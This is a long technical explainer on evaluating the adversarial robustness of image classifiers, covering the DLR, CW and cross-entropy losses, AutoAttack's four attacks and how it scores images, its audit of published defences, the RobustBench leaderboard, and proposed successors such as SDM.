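$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x, y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}.$$

With the old denominator, this loss would be constant at −1 whenever the right class ranked first and the target third, because the numerator and denominator would differ only in sign. Averaging the third and fourth logits in the denominator avoids this.

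### What the new losses found in 2020

Croce and Hein's results for two CIFAR-10 networks show how much the attack's loss can change the measured robustness. Pang and colleagues had trained one of these networks with a replacement for the cross-entropy loss.

| Attack | Accuracy left, Atzmon and colleagues | Accuracy left, Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.30% | 93.52% |
| APGD, cross-entropy, one run | 79.67% | 89.48% |
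| APGD, targeted DLR, nine target classes | 41.16% | 0.00% |
| APGD, cross-entropy, five restarts | 78.94% | 85.58% |
| APGD, untargeted DLR, five restarts | 44.50% | 0.49% |

The first comparison is uneven because the targeted attack had nine runs and cross-entropy had one. In the last two rows, both losses have the same budget, and the gap is almost as wide. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4% robust accuracy for their network. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17% for theirs, far below what cross-entropy finds, so they must have used a better test. Croce and Hein tried rescaling only on Atzmon and colleagues' network, so we don't know whether rounding also explains the failure on Pang and colleagues' network.

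The choice between CW and DLR is less clear. Croce and Hein compared the best attack with each loss and found CW up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better, so they concluded that DLR was more stable. But when both losses were used in the same attack, PGD with momentum and a step of $\epsilon/4$, CW left lower accuracy on 37 of the 43 networks and DLR on only five. The averages were almost equal because DLR left accuracy as much as 17 points lower on those five.

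CW outperformed DLR most clearly on the network of Atzmon and colleagues, where the best PGD variant left 40.21% accuracy with CW and 44.45% with DLR. The gap was almost ten points with the fixed attack, so the 5-point limit holds only if the evaluator tries several step sizes.

Cross-entropy is still useful against randomized defences. Fooling such a classifier once is not enough, and raising the cross-entropy loss keeps lowering its confidence in the right class. APGD with cross-entropy beat APGD with DLR in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on these defences, by 0.6 to 5.4 points.

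### Rescaling cross-entropy

If the scale of the logits causes the problem, an attacker can keep cross-entropy and correct the scale. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide the logits by the gap between the two highest, then multiply them by a factor recalculated at every step. They treat the gap as a constant when computing the gradient. If the overall scale is $c$, the main part of the gradient is proportional to $c(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the highest probability. This product is small when $c$ is small, and also when $c$ is large because $1 - p$ approaches zero, so they choose the intermediate value of $c$ that maximizes it. LAFEAT, an attack through a network's hidden layers, also rescales its loss.

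On the network of Atzmon and colleagues, 100 steps of PGD left 79.12% accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy, 40.12% with rescaled cross-entropy, 40.07% with CW and 45.10% with DLR. Of the 30 networks in the study, CW and DLR each did worse than ordinary cross-entropy on 12, by at most 1.5 points. Rescaled cross-entropy did worse on only one, by 0.01 points.

Yu and colleagues credit these gains to smaller rounding errors. But rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong class has in the gradient, and their comparison does not separate the two effects. On most of the CIFAR-10 networks, the gain was between one and four points, which is too small to suggest a gradient of zero. A better-scaled loss can still overestimate robustness. On one CIFAR-10 network, it left accuracy at 47.05%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 39.76%.

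### When the highest loss is not a mistake

Even without rounding errors, an attack that maximizes cross-entropy can favor the wrong picture. Suppose an attacker can reach two pictures. On the first, the network assigns probabilities of 0.40 to the right class and 0.30 to each of two wrong ones. On the second, it assigns 0.45 to the right class and 0.50 and 0.05 to the wrong ones. Only the second picture is misclassified, but the first has the higher cross-entropy loss, 0.92 against 0.80, because its right class has the lower probability. The CW loss ranks the second picture higher, at 0.11 against −0.29 for the first.

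Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, cite a 2024 proof by Robey and colleagues that maximizing cross-entropy can miss an existing adversarial example. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example in which the classifier still answers correctly after the change with the highest cross-entropy, but a margin-based attack finds a change of the same size that makes it answer wrongly. These cases prove that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. In practice, an attack that maximizes cross-entropy may still pass through a misclassified picture on its way to a higher loss, and implementations that check every step would count that picture as a success.

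This problem does not arise with two classes, because the classifier errs exactly when the correct class's probability falls below one half. If cross-entropy fails there, the cause must be numerical error or the search for an adversarial example.

### Ballot classifiers

DLR needs at least three classes because its denominator contains the third-highest logit, and the targeted form needs four. *Busting the Paper Ballot* encountered this limit with classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a scanned ballot is blank or filled. It trained six kinds of model, without any defence, on two sets of greyscale images. One set held only blank and filled bubbles, and the other also included artificial marks that were hard to classify.

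The gradient was zero at the first step of PGD on all 1,000 bubble images tested on a ResNet-20 (a common convolutional network) trained on plain bubbles. The researchers traced the cause by hand on two similar-looking marks. One had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, and gave a zero gradient, while the other had a gap of 36.6 and gave a nonzero gradient. Both results agree with the threshold gap of about 88 that Barron and colleagues calculated.

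The researchers then ran APGD with limits of up to 255/255. At that limit the attacker can replace a picture with any other, so a working attack should leave 0% accuracy. With cross-entropy, APGD left accuracy between 45.3% and 100% on five of the twelve trained models, all of them convolutional networks. On the ResNet-20 trained on plain bubbles, PGD also left accuracy at 100%, both with and without momentum.

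The researchers repaired the attack by dropping DLR's denominator, leaving only the numerator, which is the CW loss. This removes the protection against rescaling, but accuracy at 255/255 fell to 0% on all twelve models. The table shows APGD's results on the two ResNet-20 networks.

| Training images | Loss | 4/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
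| Plain bubbles | DLR numerator | 100% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| With added marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With added marks | DLR numerator | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two losses differ here only in how rounding affects them. With two classes, cross-entropy equals $\log(1 + e^{\mathrm{CW}})$, so it rises whenever the CW loss rises, and the two gradients have the same signs. In exact arithmetic, APGD would therefore take the same steps with either loss from the same starting point.

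With the better loss, the ResNet-20 trained on plain bubbles still scored 100% at perturbation limits of 4/255 and 8/255, as it did with cross-entropy, so it may really be robust to small changes.

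## How does AutoAttack combine four attacks?

Even with an adaptive step and a well-chosen loss, APGD is only one way of searching, and an evaluator who receives a new defence can't know in advance whether it will work there. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack from four attacks that tend to fail on different defences, and fixed all their settings. The user supplies a classifier that returns logits, the test images, a type of distance and an epsilon. Under L-infinity and L2 limits, the standard version then runs the attacks in this order:

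| Attack | Aim | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Raise the loss until any wrong class wins | One run of 100 iterations |
| APGD with the targeted DLR loss | Lift one chosen wrong class above the right one | Nine runs of 100 iterations, each with a different target |
| Targeted FAB | Find the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class | Nine runs of 100 iterations, each with a different target |
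| Square Attack | Cut the right class's lead by trial and error | One run of up to 5,000 queries |

A query here means sending the classifier one picture and reading its logits.

### FAB: looking for the nearest mistake

APGD looks for a high loss within a fixed epsilon. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) the year before AutoAttack. FAB looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier err, and AutoAttack counts the result only if that change is within epsilon.

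Let $m(x) = z_t(x) - z_y(x)$ be the logit of the target class $t$ minus that of the right class $y$. It is negative while the right class leads, and the decision boundary between the two classes is the set of pictures where it equals zero. That boundary is curved and has no simple formula, so FAB works with a flat approximation that it renews at every iteration:

1. **Linearise.** Around the current picture $x^i$, FAB replaces the boundary with the flat surface $m(x^i) + \nabla m(x^i)^\top (x - x^i) = 0$.
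2. **Project.** It computes the nearest point on this surface with all pixel values between 0 and 1, once starting from the current picture and once from the original.
3. **Combine.** The next picture is a weighted average of these two points, pushed slightly past the surface. The point computed from the original has a weight of at most 0.1 in the CIFAR-10 tests. It keeps the search from drifting along the boundary, away from the original.
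4. **Step back.** If the classifier gets the new picture wrong, FAB stores it if it is the closest mistake so far. It then moves 10% of the way back to the original and continues from there. This leaves it near the boundary, where it can look for a closer mistake.

After the last iteration, FAB takes three interpolation steps along the line between its best adversarial example and the original input, which usually makes the perturbation slightly smaller.

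Under an L-infinity limit, the distance to the flat surface is $|m|$ divided by the sum of the absolute entries of $\nabla m$, as long as no pixel value reaches 0 or 1. If the target class trails by 0.8 and the absolute entries add up to 40, the distance is 0.02, or about 5/255. With a 5% overshoot, FAB changes every pixel value by 0.021. If the boundary is flat there, the classifier now misclassifies the image, and the step back reduces the change to 0.0189, just short of the boundary.

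Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 raises the lead to 800 and the sum to 40,000, but the distance is still 0.02. FAB therefore takes the same steps at any scale of the logits, and the user doesn't have to choose a step size.

Pang and colleagues trained a network with a replacement for cross-entropy. PGD with cross-entropy left this network with 90.2% accuracy, while FAB left it with 0.3%. When Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by a million before running PGD, accuracy fell to 12.9% with a step size of $\epsilon/10$ and to 2.5% with $\epsilon/2$. The scale of the logits therefore explains most of cross-entropy's failure on this network, as it does on the one by Atzmon and colleagues.

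FAB still depends on the gradients of the logits. If those gradients point in useless directions, FAB's flat approximation of the decision boundary is in the wrong place, and so are its projections.

### Square Attack: searching without gradients

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduces an attack that uses no gradients. The attack makes random changes to the input and keeps those that lower the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong classes.

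Under an L-infinity limit, Square Attack begins by dividing the picture into vertical stripes one pixel wide and randomly shifting each colour channel in each stripe up or down by epsilon. At every later iteration, it chooses a square at a random position, draws either $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ for each colour channel, and adds that amount throughout the square. It then clips every value to within epsilon of its original. Because $2\epsilon$ is the full width of the permitted range, each value in the square ends up at the top or bottom of that range. With epsilon at 8/255, for example, a value 8/255 above its original either stays there or moves to 8/255 below it. The attack keeps the change only if it lowers the margin, and stops at the first misclassification.

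The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In AutoAttack they start at 80% of the picture's area, and the area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 iterations. On a 32 × 32 picture, each square's side shrinks from 29 pixels to 4. The schedule was designed for 10,000 queries and has two more halvings, but AutoAttack stops at 5,000 queries, before reaching them.

Squares suit convolutional networks, whose first layer slides a small square filter across the picture. Among patches with the same number of pixels, a square fully covers the filter in the most positions. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on an ordinary ImageNet network. An attack that changed scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, needed 401 queries on average to fool the network, while one that changed squares of uniform colour needed 73. Starting the square attack from random noise instead of stripes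 raised its average to 91.

Square Attack is most effective on networks whose gradients are misleading. A network trained with logit squeezing, a defence that penalizes large logits, kept 70.6% accuracy on handwritten digits after one run of PGD and 5.0% after 10,000 restarts. A single run of Square Attack, with up to 20,000 queries, reduced accuracy to 2.6%. On networks with useful gradients, Square Attack is much weaker than APGD because it searches by trial and error instead of using the gradient.

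### Which failures the other attacks cover

When large logits make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, the other three attacks can still work. DLR and FAB do not depend on the scale of the logits. Square Attack only checks whether the margin has fallen, and rescaling the logits does not affect the result of that check.

The same three attacks also help when the classifier correctly labels the picture with the highest cross-entropy loss. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured such a case in *SDM* at a limit of 8/255, where the loss was 1.196 on a version of the picture that the classifier got right and 1.057 on one that it got wrong.

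If the gradients themselves are misleading, only Square Attack is unaffected. FAB can sometimes succeed where APGD struggles, but it can also fail completely.

### Scoring each image by its worst result

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the classifier gets it right before any attack and all four attacks fail on it. Let $r_a(i)$ be 1 if the classifier is still right about image $i$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise, and let "no attack" count as one of the attacks. For $n$ images,

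$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a r_a(i).$$

The minimum is taken for each image separately. The result can therefore be lower than that of the best single attack, but never higher.

In practice, AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. The table shows an invented run on ten images, in which the classifier gets image 10 wrong before any attack.

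| Attack | Images it fools if run alone | Accuracy left alone | Images it receives in sequence | Newly fooled | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | – | – | 90% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1, 2, 3 | 60% | 1–9 | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 40% | 4–9 | 4, 5 | 40% |
| Targeted FAB | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 50% | 6–9 | 6 | 30% |
| Square Attack | 1, 7 | 70% | 7–9 | 7 | 20% |

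The best single attack reduces robust accuracy to 40%, and the four together reduce it to 20%. Square Attack is the weakest alone, but it is the only one that breaks image 7. Skipping images that an earlier attack has already broken reduces the number of single-image attacks from 36 to 22. Apart from random variation, the order of the attacks affects the amount of computation but not the final robust accuracy.

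The order affects how useful each attack looks. FAB fools the model on four images when it runs alone but is credited with only one in the sequence, because APGD has already fooled the model on the other three. Croce and Hein's software can also run each attack separately on every image to compare them fairly.

They did so for their 2020 evaluation. The results for six of the networks show how the best attack varies:

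| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST digits (Mądry and colleagues) | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 (2019) | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
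| Jacobian regularization, CIFAR-10 (2020) | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Replacement for cross-entropy, CIFAR-10 (Pang and colleagues, 2020) | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 (Xiao and colleagues, 2020) | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The first row is typical of an ordinary adversarially trained network, where the three gradient attacks give nearly the same result and combining all four attacks adds little. On the bilateral network, the combination beats the best single attack by almost two points.

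### The k-winners-take-all network

The last row shows most clearly why AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients. Xiao and colleagues built a network whose layers keep only their largest activations and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which activations are kept, which makes the logits jump. The gradient gives the slope between jumps but no information about the jumps.

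Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy. FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on clean pictures, so it found no adversarial examples. The two versions of APGD lowered accuracy below the published figure but still overestimated the network's robustness. Square Attack alone lowered accuracy to 20.44%.

Of the 10,000 test images, 2,044 survived Square Attack and 1,850 survived all four attacks. The two APGD attacks therefore succeeded on 194 images where Square Attack had failed, even though the gradients were poor.

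The robust accuracy of 18.50% is still an overestimate. Croce and Hein later gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, twenty times its normal budget, and robust accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Here, a larger budget for one well-suited attack lowered robust accuracy more than the three other attacks did.

### Why two of the attacks aim at chosen classes

The first release of AutoAttack used the untargeted versions of DLR and FAB. Croce and Hein switched to the targeted versions in August 2020, so figures from before and after that date may differ for the same network.

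AutoAttack uses targeted FAB partly because it requires less computation. Untargeted FAB compares the distances to the boundaries with all the wrong classes, so it needs the gradients of all the logits at every iteration. That is manageable with ten classes, but ImageNet has a thousand. Targeted FAB needs only the gradient of the difference between two logits, and it always uses nine targets, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of classes.

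The targeted attacks were also stronger. On networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Croce and Hein compared one run of the targeted attack on each of nine targets with five restarts of the untargeted attack. The targeted version left lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases for DLR and 29 of 32 for FAB. The largest gap was 12.48 points, on a network with 48.41% accuracy under untargeted DLR and 35.93% under targeted DLR. Part of the gain may come from giving the targeted attacks nine runs instead of five.

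The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original picture, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class. A run succeeds if it causes any misclassification, even into a class other than its target.

On handwritten digits, the untargeted versions were usually better. Croce and Hein used the targeted versions anyway because Square Attack beat both of them on eight of the nine digit networks tested. On the ninth, Square Attack and targeted DLR both reduced accuracy to 0%. They kept the cross-entropy attack untargeted because it is widely used and did best against randomized defences.

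### The "plus" and "rand" versions

The "plus" version keeps the standard attacks, raises APGD with cross-entropy to five restarts, and adds untargeted DLR and untargeted FAB with five restarts each. It is for evaluators who have time for a longer search, but it suits ImageNet poorly because it needs the gradients of all the logits.

The "rand" version is for classifiers that use randomness. It runs only the two untargeted APGD attacks and averages 20 gradients at each step, following the EOT method. With 100 iterations for each loss, this takes about 8,000 forward and backward passes per image, while running the targeted DLR attack on nine target classes would take 36,000.

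FAB is unsuitable for randomized classifiers because it stops on or very near the decision boundary, where a new random draw can easily restore the right answer. On one randomized CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy was 63.07% under FAB and 11.69% under APGD with cross-entropy. Croce and Hein's own tests of randomized defences included a version of Square Attack that kept a patch if it helped on average over 20 passes, but the "rand" version of the software omits this attack.

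Scoring also becomes harder, because the same image may fool the classifier on one random draw and not on the next. Croce and Hein classified each adversarial example five times and kept, for each image, the one that most often caused a mistake. On a randomized ensemble of residual networks, the two APGD attacks reduced accuracy to 48.81% and 49.37%, Square Attack to 78.61%, and the combination to 45.56%.

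### What the four attacks cost

An image that survives every attack requires the most computation. APGD uses two passes per iteration, so its cross-entropy run takes 200 passes and its nine targeted runs take 1,800. FAB uses two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, plus three forward passes at the end of each run, for a total of 2,727. Square Attack uses 5,000 forward passes. All four attacks together take 9,727 passes, more than half of them in Square Attack.

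An image that the first attack breaks takes at most 200 passes. AutoAttack uses most of its compute on images that no attack breaks, so it needs little compute on a weak network and a lot on a robust one.

In July 2025, *Less is More?*, by Melis, Scionis and colleagues, tested whether that effort is worthwhile. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the results as they added each attack. Three of their networks were adversarially trained, and the fourth used the k-winners-take-all defence. The table gives the share of images with an adversarial example under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

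| Attacks run | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT transformer | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 65.6% |
| + APGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 76.7% |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 76.7% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 86.3% |
| Average passes per image, APGD attacks only | 1,440 | 1,260 | 1,261 | 610 |
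| Average passes per image, all four attacks | 6,683 | 5,791 | 5,746 | 1,766 |

On the three adversarially trained networks, adding FAB and Square Attack broke at most one more image in a thousand and roughly quadrupled the running time. The results under an L2 limit were much the same. On the fourth network, Square Attack broke 96 of the 233 images that the other attacks had failed to break.

Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust networks and keeping the full set for cases where an evaluator suspects gradient masking. But evaluators may not suspect masking when it is present. Square Attack is one way to detect it, so an evaluator who drops the attack because the gradients look sound loses that check. The study's evidence is also limited to one dataset and includes only one network that masks its gradients.

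They also found that random starting points and EOT made almost no difference. The EOT result is weak evidence, because switching EOT on added only about one pass per image to the cross-entropy attack, whereas averaging 20 gradients at each step would have multiplied the number of passes by about twenty. The study also didn't include a randomized classifier, the case EOT was designed for.

The attacks always ran in the same order, so FAB's results show that it adds little after targeted APGD, not that it is weak on its own. Some evaluators now leave it out. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cuts the APGD attacks from 100 steps to 40, tests on a quarter of the images, and drops FAB as "significantly less effective". Croce and Hein's results from running each attack separately do not support that description in general. FAB came within half a point of targeted APGD on the CIFAR-10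 network of Mądry and colleagues and beat it by more than two points on the bilateral network. Leaving FAB out is reasonable for ordinary adversarially trained networks but riskier for unusual ones.

Evaluators can also save passes by giving each attack a different budget. *Adversarial Frontiers*, by several of the same researchers as the 2025 study, builds its ensembles step by step, each time making the addition that gains the most per extra pass. Some attacks received only 100 to 200 of a possible 1,000 passes, because running them longer rarely found a smaller change. Under an L2 limit, an ensemble with 4,000 passes per image matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 networks, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

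## What did AutoAttack show about published defences, and is it still the standard?

In 2020 Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers from recent defence papers, 43 trained to resist L-infinity changes and 6 to resist L2 changes. They used the original networks where they could get them and otherwise retrained them with the published code. AutoAttack's settings were the same for every classifier. In 48 of the 49 cases, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases, and more than 30 in 8 of those.

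The one exception was a CIFAR-10 network with a reported robust accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy only to 52.84%. The original evaluation had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 iterations per image, which is several times what AutoAttack uses. A difference of 0.03 points means little, because some papers had tested only part of the test set.

### How the ranking changed

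Most of the reductions were modest, with a median of about four points, but the large ones were concentrated among the defences that had looked best. The table lists the five highest reported figures for CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, with the older network of Mądry and colleagues for comparison.

| Defence | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training (2019) | 68.7% | 36.45% |
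| Bilateral adversarial training, one network (2019) | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled pictures (2019) | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering (2019) | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, another network (2019) | 58.6% | 29.35% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.04% |

Four of the five fell below the network they had seemed to beat by more than ten points. The fifth was the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the evaluation. It used ordinary adversarial training with more data, and the other networks near the top also used variations of adversarial training. Someone choosing a defence by its published figure would have picked the one in the first row, which failed on almost two thirds of the test images.

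### How badly each attack can fail

For each of the four attacks, Croce and Hein also looked for the network on which it fell furthest behind the best of the other three.

| Attack | Largest gap to the best attack | Networks where it beat the reported evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 89 points | 21 of 49 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | Under 12 points | 45 of 49 |
| Targeted FAB | 59 points | 39 of 49 |
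| Square Attack | 70 points | 17 of 49 |

Targeted DLR was by far the most reliable attack, and on its own it would have corrected nearly all the published figures. Each of the other three attacks failed almost completely on at least one network, though not all on the same one. Square Attack had its worst result on the network with Jacobian regularization, and targeted DLR had its worst on the k-winners-take-all network.

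Targeted DLR can overestimate robust accuracy by more than the 12-point gap, because that gap compares it only with the other three attacks and not with the true robust accuracy. A longer search with Square Attack later reduced the k-winners-take-all network's measured robust accuracy to 7.40%, about 25 points below the figure from targeted DLR.

On most networks, combining the attacks lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point compared with the best single attack, and the largest difference was about two points. The ensemble is therefore useful mainly because it avoids relying on the wrong attack.

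### Randomized defences

Croce and Hein ran a separate version of the test on six classifiers that use randomness, three of them at two limits. In all nine cases, accuracy under AutoAttack was again lower than the papers had reported, and in seven the difference was more than 10 points.

| Classifier | Limit | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of residual networks | 8/255 | 51.48% | 45.56% |
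| Yang and colleagues (2019), with adversarial training | 8/255 | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| Yang and colleagues (2019), without it | 8/255 | 40.8% | 18.2% |
| JEM-10 | 8/255 | 47.6% | 9.92% |
| JEM-1 | 8/255 | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| JEM-0 | 8/255 | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| JEM-10 | 4/255 | 72.6% | 47.97% |
| JEM-1 | 4/255 | 67.1% | 45.49% |
| JEM-0 | 4/255 | 50.8% | 42.55% |

The three JEM classifiers, from a 2020 paper by Grathwohl and colleagues, differ in how much randomness affects their answers, and JEM-0 is affected little. At 8/255, JEM-10 had an advantage of almost 28 points over JEM-0 in the reported figures, but less than four under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein made adversarial examples for JEM-0 and reused them on JEM-1 and JEM-10 instead of attacking those two directly, so a direct attack might reduce the remaining advantage further.

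### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) turned the evaluation into a public leaderboard. It fixes the threat models so that entries can be compared. L-infinity changes are limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and to 4/255 on ImageNet, and L2 changes are limited to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The leaderboard accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, give the same answer every time and do not run an optimization loop to classify a picture. Croce and colleagues knew of no standard attack that worked reliably on defences outside these rules.

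To enter a network, a researcher runs the benchmark's code on it and submits the result. The maintainers then repeat the evaluation independently. If AutoAttack raises a warning that its result may be unreliable, the maintainers try attacks adapted to the defence. Anyone may submit a lower result from a different attack. The leaderboard shows AutoAttack's result and the lowest known result in separate columns, and ranks the networks by the lowest known result.

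The two columns disagreed about first place when RobustBench listed these CIFAR-10 networks in April 2026:

| Rank | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 (2024) | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
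| 7 | The fourth network with MeanSparse (2024) | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

The leading network learned from 300 million synthetic images in addition to the usual training set. MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after training, raised the leading network's measured robustness under AutoAttack by 1.6 points and the fourth network's by 1.0 point. But when evaluators ran APGD with BPDA to get around the added operation, both networks scored below their versions without MeanSparse, so the apparent gains came from AutoAttack's weakness.

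Such large corrections are rare on the leaderboard. For 16 of its 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks, the lowest known robust accuracy was below AutoAttack's figure. In 11 cases, the original researchers had added one more attack, MultiTargeted, which lowered the figure by at most 0.13 points. The other five corrections ranged from 0.37 to 11.1 points. The remaining 82 networks may have such errors too, since the leaderboard does not record how hard anyone has tried to break them.

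In May 2026, a Swin-L transformer from the MIMIR project ranked first for ImageNet in the model list that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software. It classified 78.62% of clean pictures correctly and 59.68% under attack. Another Swin-L network was second, with 59.56% under attack. That difference amounts to six pictures in a sample of 5,000, the number used by the software's example command for ImageNet.

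These figures show real progress since 2020, because the test and the perturbation limits have stayed the same. The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's evaluation had 59.53% robust accuracy, and the only ImageNet network they tested at 4/255 had 27.6%. A network with no defence still scores zero on both datasets.

However, the leaderboard has few recent defences. In July 2026, Bunzel's *VanillaBench* analysed all 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks in the L-infinity ranking and found none published after 2024, so a newer defence could be stronger than the leader without appearing there. *VanillaBench* also used the AutoAttack accuracies instead of the lowest known ones, and therefore named the MeanSparse network, with 75.28%, as the most robust.

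Bunzel mainly asked how much accuracy on clean pictures these networks lose. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 networks, there was a published figure for exactly the same architecture with ordinary training. The robust versions were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures. The ten most robust networks averaged 93.65% on clean pictures, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5%. AutoAttack does not measure this loss, so RobustBench reports clean accuracy next to robust accuracy.

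### How researchers used the test in 2026

New defence papers still use AutoAttack, often alongside weaker attacks. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues proposed a small module that rescales a network's internal signals. They added it to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and compared it with earlier modules of the same kind. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results.

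| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| + CAS (2021) | 82.45% | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| + CIFS (2021) | 80.62% | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| + RiFT (2023) | 85.57% | 50.79% | 46.21% |
| + FTA2C (2026) | 82.35% | 52.03% | 45.42% |
| + The new module | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

The new module appears to add 9.5 points of robustness under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. The PGD gain is still 9.5 points even with 100 steps, but it falls to 4.1 under the C&W attack, which is based on the difference between logits, so much of the apparent gain probably depends on the attack's objective. CAS and CIFS also seem to help under PGD, but under AutoAttack both leave the network less robust than adversarial training alone.

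The new module still has the highest AutoAttack figure in the comparison. But the main results give only one combined figure for AutoAttack, so readers can't tell which of its attacks succeeded. If Square Attack had succeeded on many images where the gradient attacks failed, that would suggest masked gradients. Reporting the four attacks separately would let readers check this, and would take almost no extra work if the evaluator already runs them all.

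Other researchers shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports that its shortened version gives figures about half a point higher than RobustBench's for the same networks. That error is small for most purposes, but it is larger than the gap between the two leading ImageNet networks, so shortened and full results should not appear in the same ranking.

### Two proposed replacements

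Croce and colleagues promised to replace AutoAttack if another attack with no settings to tune proved consistently stronger on a wide range of networks with similar computation. Adaptive Auto Attack, published in 2022, was designed for the same role. It uses its successful attacks on a network to choose starting directions for later ones, and it stops attacking images that seem hard to break so that it can use more iterations on others. Its designers tested it on almost 50 defences and reported lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack with about a tenth of the iterations. RobustBench still used AutoAttack as its standard test in 2026.

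The more recent candidate is Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), which Liu and colleagues published in May 2026. It takes ordinary PGD steps of fixed size but changes the objective in stages. The first stage lowers the probability of the right class, $p_y$. While the classifier is still right, each later stage $n$ tries to raise

$$\frac{p_\tau - p_y}{p_\tau - p_{(n)}},$$

where $p_\tau$ is the highest probability of any wrong class and $p_{(n)}$ is the $n$-th highest probability overall. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The numerator is negative until the attack succeeds, so the attack can raise the ratio either by closing the gap between the two leading classes or by pushing down the class in place $n$. Pushing that class down leaves more probability for the leading wrong class. The idea resembles the DLR loss, but SDM uses probabilities instead of logits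 and works its way down the ranking from one stage to the next.

With 500 steps, SDM repeats a cycle of five 25-step stages four times. Each stage starts from the image the previous one produced. Liu and colleagues compared SDM with AutoAttack on ResNet-34 networks trained with four kinds of adversarial training. They also built a version of AutoAttack that uses SDM in place of APGD. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, converted from their success rates.

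| Training | APGD alone | SDM alone | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 42.72% | 41.21% | 41.30% | 40.98% |
| MART | 50.63% | 45.57% | 44.90% | 44.65% |
| HAT | 52.34% | 47.08% | 46.76% | 46.22% |
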